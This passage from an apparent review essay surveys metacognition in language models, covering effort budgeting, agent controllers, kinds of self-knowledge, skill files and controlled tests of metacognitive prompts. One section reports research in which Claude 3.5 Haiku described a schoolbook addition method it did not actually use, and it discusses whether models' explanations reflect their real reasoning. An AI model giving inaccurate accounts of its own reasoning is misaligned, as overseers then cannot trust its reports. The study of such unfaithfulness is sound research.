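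The plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget mattered. When the model also had to keep to its own limit for each problem, the average fell to −0.60. The negative score exaggerates the failure, because the random orders did not have to set limits for each problem. But the model's limits were clearly poor, since replacing them with equal shares of the budget, for the same problems in the same order, recovered 57% of the difference between the two scoring methods.

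Failures to recognise impossible problems accounted for only some of the errors. When ten versions of the models made new plans for groups containing only problems they had already solved, the scores with binding limits were still negative in 66 of 71 groups.

### Agents that must persist, switch or ask for help

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a program for running code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists what an agent has to judge as it works, including what it does not know, when to check something, how much effort the task will take and when the task is finished. These judgements should be easier with feedback from tools than before the task starts.

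In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use that feedback. They gave six models sets of six problems with one shared budget, with or without tools. They also recorded how each model did on each problem alone with different amounts of effort, then used these results to find the best division of the budget. That division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and tied in the other. They chose the division with hindsight, so no real planner could be expected to match it.

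The shortfall varied greatly. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 5% of the best division in mathematics and abstract reasoning, but fell short by 11% to 37% in programming. Tencent's Hy-3 fell short by at least 46% in every subject.

Four of the models changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs with tools. By Wang and colleagues' strict definition, GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. When the budget was tight, most models typically ran out because they had used too much of it on other problems. When it was looser, they typically gave up after making some progress on a problem they had already shown they could solve. An agent that is better at giving up would avoid running out this way, but might more often abandon problems it could solve.

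Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that made three of the models try every problem briefly before spending more effort on any of them. In programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 solved problems to 4.10, and the other two models also improved. But in abstract reasoning, Hy-3's average fell from 1.22 to 0.48. This is probably because a brief look at an abstract puzzle may reveal much less about whether more work will help than a short test of a program does.

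Asking for help is another response to difficulty. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), several agents work on a problem together, and each learns when to endorse another agent's solution, propose a new one or defer to a human expert. Such a system has to detect when its own solutions are inadequate, but most models handled a similar choice badly in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

### Does a reasoning model need a separate planning stage?

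Reasoning models already change approach, check their work and write more about harder problems. A separate planning stage could therefore repeat what they learned in training. ROI-Reasoning's results partly support this objection, because training on correct answers alone produced most of the improvement. Removing Meta-R1's planning stage also barely affected its accuracy. In *TRIAGE*, longer reasoning helped models recognise questions that had no answer. Ten models left 47% of these out of their plans when they reasoned at length and 26% when they did not.

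But adjusting effort during the work is different from planning it. Fan and colleagues found that models spent more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation fell from 0.33 in exams of five questions to 0.11 in exams of 20, where careful allocation mattered more. They suggest that a model keeps going once it has started a difficult question, without having decided beforehand that the question deserves the effort. That can work well for a single question but badly when several share a budget. Longer reasoning also made models more accurate in *TRIAGE* without reliably improving how they divided their effort.

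*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence for separate control. In its system, workers attempt the task while a controller decides what they should do next. The controller updates its notes on what the work has established, proposes several next steps, compares their value with the remaining budget and sends the workers instructions, such as to extend a proof, check a doubtful step or start again. The comparison agent used the same models, workers and maximum number of model calls, but it read the whole history and made each decision in one call.

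With the largest budgets, all three models scored higher on all four tests when they used the separate controller. The average gain on each test was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. On a test of rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that can only be run, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with the separate controller and 63.7% without it.

Part of this advantage may have come from persistence. On that test, GPT-5.5 without the separate controller stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the systems with the controller used nearly all of theirs. But making more calls did not help Claude Opus 4.8 much when it worked without the controller. A larger budget raised its calls from 376 to 768, but its score only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The controller also kept shorter notes and used its memory differently, so the experiment does not show that the separate planning steps caused the gain.

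Some of the benefit may have come from better monitoring. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers on a set of difficult proofs was barely better than chance at identifying correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. The controller's verdicts on the same kind of work reached 0.88. The gap was smaller for the other two models.

Separate control can also hurt performance. When Opus had only 400 calls to rebuild a program, it scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it, because planning used up calls that could have gone to the rebuilding. Scores on chess problems were also lower with the controller. When Dahal and colleagues examined a sample of those runs, the extra checking seemed to have unsettled answers that were already correct.

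## Declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge: what each would mean for a model

A controller that decides whether to extend a proof or start again needs information about what tends to work for the model it steers. Students have similar knowledge about themselves, which psychologists divide into declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge. Engineers have borrowed these terms but often apply them to knowledge of the task, which need not include knowledge of the model's own thinking.

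### Knowing that and knowing how

In 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A student can show that she knows the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 by stating the date, but she shows that she knows how to ride a bicycle by riding one. Ryle also argued that acting intelligently cannot always mean consulting a rule first, because choosing and applying a suitable rule takes intelligence too, and a rule for doing that would need another rule. Similarly, a model with written instructions in its prompt still has to be able to follow them.

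Psychologists later renamed the two kinds declarative and procedural knowledge. Each kind can be about the world or about one's own thinking, which gives four combinations.

| | Knowing that (declarative) | Knowing how (procedural) |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | The Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 | Working out a percentage |
| About one's own thinking | "I forget dates faster than arguments" | Testing oneself and spotting what has not sunk in |

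Only the bottom row is metacognitive. A model that can recall dates and work out percentages has both kinds of knowledge in the top row but could still have none of the knowledge in the bottom row.

Janis Jacobs and Scott Paris, who studied children's reading in the 1980s, and later Schraw and Moshman added conditional knowledge to the bottom row. Liu and colleagues describe it as knowing when and why a strategy is appropriate. For a language model, the three kinds of knowledge might look like this.

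| Kind | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | "I often make mistakes when I multiply long numbers without writing out the steps." | Compare the claim with the model's actual results |
| Procedural | "To check a product, I divide it by one of the numbers and see whether I get the other." | Have the model check some products without explaining how |
| Conditional | "I should do this when the numbers are long and I have no calculator, because that is when I make mistakes." | See whether it checks those products and leaves easy ones alone |

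A model could produce all of these example sentences by imitating what people write about themselves, so the tests matter more than the wording. The declarative claim also has to be true of the particular model making it, since a newer model might multiply long numbers well.

Conway-Smith distinguishes metacognitive knowledge from instructions such as "focus on your breathing", which prescribe a mental action without stating a fact about the person. "Check your answer" is another such instruction. A model can follow it without any knowledge of its own strengths or weaknesses, so careful checking in response to a prompt is not evidence of metacognitive knowledge.

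### The same terms for different things

Several papers on language models use these terms. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin et al., 2024) applies them to the information a model needs to answer a question. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) surveys the reusable skills that engineers give agents, and *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) proposes a way to store plans. The table compares their usage with that of MetaRAG, the question-answering pipeline, and with Conway-Smith's account of people.

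| Source | Declarative | Procedural | Is it about the thinker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (MetaRAG) | A list of common errors | Checks of whether the model and the passages contain enough information | One of the checks is |
| Li and colleagues | Facts needed for a question | A general plan for answering it | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Stored facts and events | Reusable skills, including written ones | Not usually |
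| Leung and colleagues | Facts, which they call semantic memory | A readable map of goals and what each one requires | No |
| Conway-Smith (people) | Facts and strategies a person can state | Automatic routines that a person often cannot describe | Yes |

MetaRAG's error list describes mistakes that are common in answering multi-hop questions, whichever model is used. GPT-3.5's assessment of its own knowledge ("I can answer this") is a statement about the model, so psychologists would call it declarative. The table matching each diagnosis to a remedy is a good example of conditional knowledge, although Zhou and colleagues don't use the term. The table is part of the surrounding program, so GPT-3.5 doesn't need to contain that knowledge.

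Leung and colleagues use "procedural" in almost the opposite way from Conway-Smith, for whom procedural knowledge is the kind that people cannot easily put into words. Leung and colleagues want it written down so that people can inspect and correct it, which is hard to do with knowledge stored in a model's parameters. In an example from the video game Minecraft, they write out that a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, that mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to the simplest steps.

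Conditional knowledge is even harder to place. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) follows a classification from education that divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive. It puts the criteria for choosing among methods under procedural knowledge and knowing which strategy works in which situation under metacognitive knowledge, although the two are nearly the same.

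*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, uses the psychological terms only as vocabulary and warns against treating them as evidence that machine memory works like human memory. This is sensible, because calling a file "procedural memory" does not change how a model uses it. The label misleads engineers who assume that the model will use the file quickly and automatically, as a person uses a practised skill.

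### Do facts or plans help more?

Li and colleagues tested 32 models on 13 datasets to find out which kind of knowledge helps more. They gave GPT-4 each question and its answer, and had it separate the necessary facts from a general plan. The models then attempted each question with the facts, the plan, both or neither. For each kind of hint, the score was the share of errors that it removed:

score = (original error rate − error rate with the hint) ÷ original error rate

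If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without a hint and 30 wrong with a plan as the hint, the plan scores (40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 0.25. A hint that removed every error would score 1, and one that added errors would score below zero. Some of the published averages follow.

| Dataset | Plan | Facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 5.14 | 2.15 | 6.68 |
| MultiArith (school arithmetic) | 5.15 | 3.70 | 7.69 |
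| CommonsenseQA | 1.17 | −0.06 | 1.45 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.47 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.01 | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.64 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| MATH, level 3 | 1.33 | 4.52 | 6.07 |

Most of these figures exceed 1, the formula's maximum. Li and colleagues must have rescaled them, perhaps by multiplying by 10 or 100 or by adding up the results of several models, but they do not explain how. If they treated every dataset the same way, readers can still tell from the figures which hint helped more, but not by how much.

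Hints that gave facts helped more than hints that gave plans on ten datasets (Li and colleagues write nine). Plans helped more on GSM8K, MultiArith and CommonsenseQA, which Li and colleagues describe as reasoning with simple logic. But the ten include four parts of the MMLU exam collection, three levels of MATH and two halves of ARC. If each collection is counted once, facts helped more on only four and plans on three. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the two kinds of hint were almost level, at 0.80 and 0.72.

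The hints may also have given away different amounts of the answer. If a question asks which planet has the most moons, the fact "Saturn has more known moons than any other planet" answers it, while a plan to compare the planets' moons adds almost nothing. For the pen problem, the facts mostly repeat numbers already in the question, while a plan to multiply, subtract and multiply again supplies most of the reasoning. GPT-4 was given the answers when it wrote the hints, so the results may partly reflect how much of each answer ended up in the facts and how much in the plan. In some datasets, Li and colleagues shuffled the facts and added irrelevant ones because the order of the facts could reveal the plan, but a single fact could still reveal the answer.

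Larger models made better use of both kinds of hint, but the benefit from facts grew faster than the benefit from plans. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan depends more on a model's own abilities than using a fact does. This fits Ryle's point that a rule is only useful to someone who can apply it. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, though, and newer ones may follow plans much better.

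Neither hint describes the model, so the experiment is about the top row of the two-by-two table, despite its title. A metacognitive version could add a sentence about the model's own record, such as "You often forget to subtract items that someone has thrown away", and compare it with a similar sentence that is true of a different model.

### How knowing that becomes knowing how

Conway-Smith uses a theory by the psychologist John Anderson to explain how people turn instructions into skills. In this theory, procedural knowledge consists of production rules, which pair a condition with an action. A beginner has to recall an instruction, keep it in mind and carry it out step by step. This is slow and takes up working memory, which can hold only a limited amount at once. With practice, the situation starts to trigger the action, and the person no longer needs to recall the instruction. Psychologists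 call this proceduralization. The student who used to remind herself to self-test now does it when she reaches the end of a page, without a reminder.

Conway-Smith's evidence that this happens with metacognition is mostly indirect. In some experiments, for example, people who often feel self-conscious were less likely than others to perform badly under pressure. Conway-Smith suggests that they have had so much practice at regulating their emotions that they do it automatically. But other experiments produced mixed results. The dissertation develops computer models and reinterprets earlier findings, but it doesn't test the theory on new participants.

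A language model cannot proceduralize an instruction in its prompt by following it repeatedly, because it still relies on the instruction's text each time. An equivalent of proceduralization would have to happen in training. Evidence of it would be a trained model that carries out the procedure in the right situations without the instruction and with fewer written steps than before.

*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment, uses Anderson's theory that skills come from practice to argue that a model trained only on text learns descriptions of procedures but not the procedures themselves. In its example, models know the tests that Warren Buffett applies to an investment, but not their order or when to reject the investment outright. Leung and colleagues, by contrast, think that models absorb many procedures from text but have no explicit version of them that anyone can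 inspect or change.

The claim in *InvestPhilBench* seems too strong, because predicting each line of a worked solution is a kind of practice, and in reinforcement learning models attempt problems and learn from the results. But the paper's example may be right, since a model can learn to add from text without learning to apply Buffett's tests in order.

### Remembering a rule without a reminder

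*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can turn instructions into automatic behaviour. In the procedural part, a model receives a new rule with one to three examples. After 10 to 15 turns of misleading conversation, it gets a problem where the rule applies, with no reminder to use it. Only its first attempt counts. One rule defines an operation as a Ω b = 2a + b², so the right answer to 3 Ω 4 is 22.

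The 17 models scored between 46.67% and 76.67%, with Claude Opus 4.1 just ahead of several others, while five doctoral students all scored 100%. The top five models got 93.8% on simple formatting rules but only 60.0% on procedures that combined several rules. The best overall score, 65.3% for DeepSeek-R1, is harder to interpret because it includes a rating of how much an earlier theme influenced a model's creative writing. The bands for that rating stop at 95, yet Qin and colleagues also report a score of 100% for the students on this rating.

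These scores are not good evidence about proceduralization. The exchange is about 500 tokens, so the rule is still in the prompt when the model needs it, and the model can answer by rereading it. The students had also seen only a few examples of each rule, so they were probably remembering the rule rather than acting out of habit.

The test measures whether a situation prompts a model to use a rule it has already seen, which is closer to conditional knowledge. Memory systems that store information outside the model did not reliably help. One raised its model's procedural score from 51% to 60%, but another lowered a different model's from about 51% to 27%. All the procedural rules concern things like tools and formats, so it is unclear whether models would do as well with a rule about their own thinking.

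### Handbooks and skill files

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own handbook of useful methods. The model solved a problem, reviewed its solution and wrote "behaviors", each with a name and a one-line instruction. It produced 1,457 behaviors from 60 past competition mathematics problems. For each new problem, a search program added the 40 most similar behaviors to the prompt.

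With the handbook, models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens with similar or better accuracy. Didolkar and colleagues point out that the notes make the prompt longer, but that models use less compute to process prompts than to write answers.

They describe the handbook as procedural knowledge, unlike the facts in ordinary retrieval systems. But the example in their prompt is a fact, that the area of a circle is πr². Another behavior is a method for dividing by a fraction, and a third is to estimate whether an answer is reasonable. In one solution, the model used the last two when it divided 10 by ⅔ to get 15, then checked that the answer was more than 10, as it should be when dividing by a number below 1. Only the estimate resembles metacognition, and none of these behaviors is a fact about the model. The handbook also works like ordinary retrieval, because a program finds text and the model reads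 it.

Didolkar and colleagues then tried to remove the need for the handbook. They had a model solve problems with the behaviors in its prompt, then fine-tuned four other models on its solutions, leaving the behaviors out of the training prompts. The fine-tuned models were also tested without the handbook. At nearly every token limit, they were more accurate than models trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems, and their outputs were shorter. The solutions produced with the behaviors were only slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones (44.4% against 42.7%), so more accurate training data is less likely to explain the gain.

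This comes much closer to proceduralization, since the models kept the benefit without having the instructions. However, the solutions they learned from often mention behaviors by name. If a fine-tuned model writes "I'll use the inclusion–exclusion principle" before applying it, it is still recalling an instruction, but from its training rather than the prompt. Counting how often this happens, and testing whether the model can do without naming the behavior, would help to separate a remembered instruction from a skill.

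Tsui's fine-tuning made models better at correcting their own errors without being prompted to, and this ability is a better candidate for a metacognitive skill.

Engineers now give many agents skill files, with instructions for jobs such as fixing a certain kind of bug. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as having four parts:

skill = (when it applies, what to do, when to stop, how to call it)

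They compare skills to the routines of human experts, which run automatically and leave working memory free. A file of written instructions works differently, because the model has to read it and it takes up space in the prompt. In Anderson's terms, an agent following such a file is still a beginner with a manual. Some skills are programs that the agent runs, but then the know-how is in the program rather than in the agent. The files can still be very useful, because a tested manual saves the agent from working out the same procedure again.

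Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points, because some were wrong or too specific. Didolkar and colleagues' model did better with its own notes, perhaps because a rule such as inclusion–exclusion applies to many problems, while a fix for one piece of software may not work for another.

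### A model that adds one way and describes another

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a harder case for self-knowledge. Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit exactly. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

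When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. Claude could add, and it correctly described a method of addition, but it was wrong to say it had used that method.

Human experts also struggle to describe what they do, and Conway-Smith mentions a proposed name for this, "expertise-induced amnesia". But experts have usually followed explicit instructions at some stage and then stopped needing them. Claude's mental addition shows no sign of having begun as the school method, so it looks like a procedure that never had a declarative stage.

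Other models add in ways even less like the methods taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating it. According to Goodfire's *A geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B uses the same internal mechanism to add 7 and 9 and to work out which day comes two days after Friday. An accurate description of how these models add would probably sound strange, and their training text would contain few such descriptions.

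*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and that this computation may never use whatever produced the answer. Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether it did. If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the model may have had no access to it, or may have used it without mentioning it.

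*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it uses a different standard. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar questions, and it finds that models' explanations do help. Claude's account of addition could pass this test, since someone who believed it would correctly predict that Claude can add 37 and 58. The explanation would fail only on sums where the two methods give different answers.

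For many purposes, prediction is the more useful standard. The student does not need to know how her brain stores dates to know that she forgets them. Similarly, a model that correctly reports that it makes mistakes with long sums has useful declarative knowledge, even if it is wrong about how it adds. But a false account of its method could lead it to the wrong remedy. If Claude got a sum wrong and blamed the carrying, it would be trying to fix a step it never took.

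The addition example is a single case from an older model, and Anthropic notes that its tracing method captures only part of what happens inside the model. In the same work, Claude's written steps for finding the square root of 0.64 matched its internal activity. So Claude's accounts of its own reasoning are sometimes right, but readers can't tell which ones are right from the accounts alone.

### Where would conditional knowledge be?

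Engineers could put conditional knowledge in the prompt, in a separate program or in the model itself. A skill file can state when the skill applies, but the model has to recognise the situation. With Didolkar and colleagues' handbook, a search program mostly decided which behaviors applied by choosing those similar to the question. It searched only once, at the start, so a model that needed a different method halfway through could not look it up. Didolkar and colleagues suggest training models to consult the handbook as they work.

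In Anderson's theory, a learned skill needs no separate store of conditional knowledge, because every production rule includes the condition that triggers it. A reasoning model that starts checking its work when a calculation gets complicated may have learned something similar. Such knowledge is quick to use but hard to inspect, and it leaves out the "why" in the psychologists' definition. A student who tests herself because it reveals what she has forgotten can work out that this won't help with a chapter she hasn't read. She couldn't work that out from a rule that only links self-testing to reaching the end of a page.

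*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* finds that AI systems usually store metacognitive knowledge as free text, without stating when it applies or testing whether it is true. For example, a note might read "double-check your answer" without specifying for which tasks. Stav and colleagues found that revising helped Claude Haiku 4.5 with logic puzzles but hurt it in Codenames, where the note would be bad advice.

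The right conditions also depend on the model. Under Zhang's formula for self-correction, revising can help a weaker model but harm a stronger one. A company that upgrades an agent's model but keeps the old skill files may be giving the new model advice that was true only for the old one.

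## Controlled tests of whether the psychology adds anything

A higher score in one experiment doesn't show why a design worked. Advice that helps one model can harm another. An engineer who adds planning, monitoring and evaluating to a model also gives it a longer prompt, more computation and often a clearer description of the task. Any of these could raise the score even if the psychology were wrong.

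### Five controls

Suppose a program has a model rate the difficulty of each school arithmetic problem, solve it, score the solution and try again if the score is low. In this invented example, the model gets 75% of the problems right by itself and 78% with the program. Five controls would help find the source of the 3-point gain.

| Control | If the gain disappears | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
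| A strong plain baseline, with a step-by-step prompt that someone has tested as carefully as the program | The program only made up for a weak prompt | Something in the program helps, possibly just the extra computation |
| Equal tokens and calls, which the plain model spends on more attempts and a majority vote | The extra computation caused the gain | The way the program uses its computation matters |
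| The same steps under neutral names, such as "step A" for "metacognitive monitoring" | The psychological words caused the gain | The words are unnecessary, but the steps may still matter |
| Stages removed or put in a different order | The missing stage or the original order mattered | That stage or order is unnecessary |
| Random values in place of the monitor's output | The program was using information from the monitor | The monitor's judgements added nothing |

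The controls should match the number of tokens as well as the number of calls, because one call can produce ten words or ten thousand. For the last control, the best way to get random values is to shuffle the monitor's own ratings between problems. The program then makes about the same number of extra attempts, but on randomly chosen problems.

Using neutral names tests only the vocabulary. If "step A" works as well as "metacognitive monitoring", the theory could still be right about what the step should do. A companion test would keep the psychological headings and remove the instructions under them. If that version also gained 3 points, the headings alone would be enough to produce the gain.

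Removing stages is a better test of the theory because Nelson and Narens's account predicts what should happen. Without the monitor, the program should choose its extra attempts no better than chance. If control is removed instead, the monitor should be as accurate as before but have no effect on the answers.

### How many questions would these tests need?

A small gain is hard to distinguish from luck. When two methods answer separate sets of questions, this formula gives the number of questions each needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level:

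questions per method ≈ 15.7 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ gain²

At 75% accuracy, reliably detecting a 3-point gain requires 15.7 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03², or about 3,300 questions per method. A study with 659 questions, the number in Oh's trial, could reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more.

Researchers can use fewer questions if both methods answer the same ones, because only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the questions, about 870 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gain. If they make up 20%, it takes about 1,740. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so it is large enough to detect that gain only if they make up no more than about 15%.

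The number of questions matters most when the neutral and psychological prompts seem to perform equally well. If each scored 75% on separate sets of 659 questions, the true difference could still be almost 5 points either way. Researchers should also try several wordings of each prompt, since two neutral wordings can also score several points apart.

### Controls in existing studies

| System | Plain baseline | Equal computation | Neutral names | Stages removed | Random monitor |
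|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRAG | Yes | No | No | Parts of evaluating | No |
| Oh's Monitor-Generate-Verify | No | Similar token limits, but more time | No | No | No |
| Elenjical and colleagues' Think² | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dahal and colleagues' separate controller | An agent without the controller | Same limit on calls | No | No | For the final choice only |
| The program in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* | Yes | Same number of attempts in one test | No | Yes | Yes |

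The last system comes closest to a full set of controls. It asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its feeling of knowing before it answers and its confidence afterwards. A small classifier, fitted to 100 other questions, uses the two ratings to decide whether to stop or try again, up to four attempts. If there are several attempts, another call picks one. The random version makes the same average number of attempts but ignores the ratings when deciding whether to retry.

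| Version | Right answers out of 100 | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44 | 1 |
| Full program | 47 | 2.58 |
| Random retries | 45.7 (average) | 2.58 |
| No rating before the answer | 45 | 2.83 |
| No rating after the answer | 42 | 3.06 |
| New attempts see none of the earlier answers or ratings | 45 | 4 |
| New attempts see all the earlier reasoning | 40 | 3.09 |

The paper concludes that the gain came from directing the retries rather than from making more attempts. But the full program beat random retries by only 1.3 questions, and detecting a difference that small would take about 23,000 separate questions per version. The other differences in the table are also too small to show which parts of the program matter.

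The ratings did contain information, though. When the program stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time with real ratings and 42.6% with random ones. This barely affected the final score, partly because new attempts seldom helped. Even if the program had always picked the best of four attempts, it would have got only 53 questions right.

The same paper reports a larger test, on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. The program raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% and cost $0.78 per question. Making the model think longer in a single attempt raised accuracy to 51.5% and cost $0.67. The 5.4-point difference between the two methods is large enough to detect with this many questions, so longer thinking probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

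The larger test did not include random retries, so the gain could have come from the ratings or just from more varied attempts. The program prompts the model to use a different method each time, which could help even if the model's stated doubts were meaningless.

At the end of each run, an agent chooses which of its candidate answers to submit. Dahal and colleagues compared this choice with a random pick from the same final candidates. On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 beat the random pick by 11 points with the separate controller and by 3 points without it. This suggests that the controller helped GPT-5.5 recognise good answers.

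Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a different pattern on long reasoning problems. The controller raised its score by 9.2 points, the largest gain in the study, but the version without the controller did slightly better relative to random choice. The gain seems to have come from producing a correct candidate more often, which happened in 10 percentage points more runs.

Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of removing individual stages or match token use, and that some differences may not be statistically significant. The controller's smallest lead was 0.4 percentage points on 507 problems, or two problems.

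### The same guidance for 15 models

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) tested guidance from cognitive science on 15 open models. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, focusing on relevant facts and checking a step. GPT-4.1 marked these elements in the models' written reasoning, and the researchers worked out which sequences of elements went with correct answers for each type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned the sequences into instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, think of ways to resolve them and consider where each would lead.

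Each model attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types, and it had originally got half of the problems right. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues added the instructions. Ill-structured problems lack the clear goals and known methods of well-structured ones.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
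| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +2.6 | +4.4 |

Li and colleagues think weaker models struggle to follow a plan and solve the problem at the same time. That would explain why one 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 13.1 points. But Olmo-3-7B, also in the weakest group, gained 6.7 points.

They expected guidance to help most with ill-structured problems because they had found that, as problems became less structured, people kept checking their own work about as much as before, while models checked theirs much less. This prediction is useful because it comes from comparing models with human reasoning, but the results support it only weakly. In the strongest group, the gain was 3.8 points larger on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

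Dilemmas account for all of that difference. The strongest models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas. On the other two ill-structured types they gained an average of 5.2, slightly less than on well-structured problems. Guided models may have scored better on dilemmas partly because they answered more like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote the guidance, and when a problem had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 compared the model's response with Claude's.

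The main comparison was between guided and unguided runs. A better control would be instructions of the same length, also written by Claude, but with the steps reordered or taken from another type of problem. If those instructions helped as much as the originals, the particular sequence of steps would not matter.

### When the prompts do harm

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested two short prompts on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was an instruction to verify each step before continuing, and the other was an instruction to criticise the reasoning and correct any errors. Larger models then scored every step as right, partly flawed or wrong.

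The prompts lowered the average score in 78% of the conditions. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, which would put a typical piece of reasoning produced with one of these prompts at about the 44th percentile of reasoning produced without it. The scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not the accuracy of the answers, and the two can differ. In Advani's example, a model works out 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12, which uses the wrong percentage and multiplies incorrectly but still gives the right answer.

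Advani blames "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model writes text that looks like reflection and introduces new errors. As evidence, the paper reports that self-criticism reduced calculation errors from 60.3% to 56.1% of the flawed steps, while the shares of made-up facts and unjustified conclusions rose. But these are shares of all errors, so when one falls, others must rise, even if self-criticism created no new errors. The lower scores are better evidence of harm, although an unrelated instruction of the same length might also have distracted the models.

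Larger and newer models don't necessarily benefit from these prompts either. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Simply asking them to check their own answers did not improve any of them on GSM8K. The newer models may have made too few mistakes on these problems for checking to help, which would fit Zhang's formula for self-correction.

Some prompts tell a model that it is good at judging its own certainty and can access its internal signals. Earlier work found that such prompts made models' expressions of doubt match their uncertainty better, based on how people interpret those expressions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that, with a prompt of this kind, the levels of confidence behind different expressions became harder to tell apart, and their relationship with accuracy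 stayed about the same. A user might therefore find the model's wording more natural without learning any more about which answers to trust.

### Training a model to judge itself

Training might change more than the wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment that comes close to testing neutral names. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its stated confidence match its internal confidence. They used the same factual questions with six system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question.

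Prompts that described confidence as an internal signal worked better than a simple prompt that described it as the chance of being correct. Telling the model that it was aware of its own thinking, along with giving it a rough guide to the confidence scale, also helped. The psychological language may have contributed to these gains, but the simple prompt also described the wrong goal, because the training was meant to make stated confidence match internal confidence, whether or not the answer was correct. A fairer control would explain the real goal without mentioning metacognition.

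*Mirroring the Mind* (2026) trained models on written reasoning that included metacognitive behaviour, either created from scratch or rewritten from the model's own attempts. Both versions answered multi-hop questions more accurately than the methods they were compared with and used fewer tokens. Longer answers therefore cannot explain the gain, but the new reasoning may also have been clearer or contained fewer mistakes. Researchers could separate these effects by training another model on equally clear and correct reasoning without the metacognitive parts.

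If training teaches a model to monitor itself in general, its confidence estimates should also improve in subjects it wasn't trained on. But a model trained on history might learn only which kinds of history question it tends to get wrong, and then there would be no reason for its confidence estimates in mathematics to improve. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* found that the benefit often stayed within the training subject, and Liu and colleagues treat the generality of these skills as an open question.

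There may not be a single skill to transfer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own accuracy do not all learn the same thing. Each model gives its percentage chance of being right before it answers, so it can't base the prediction on an answer it has written. It could still learn to recognise hard questions or to use an internal signal, and only using the signal would require knowledge of its own thinking.

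### Prediction or relabelling?

These results could mean that the psychology predicts which parts of a system matter and where they fail, or only that it gives new names to methods engineers already had.

Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control implies that a system can have a useful signal and fail to act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* found this in nine models. The models' feeling-of-knowing ratings generally predicted whether they would be right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were unsure. Adding control to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy from 16% to 42% on questions where its confidence was low, as the theory predicts, and lowered it from 67% to 64% where its confidence was high.

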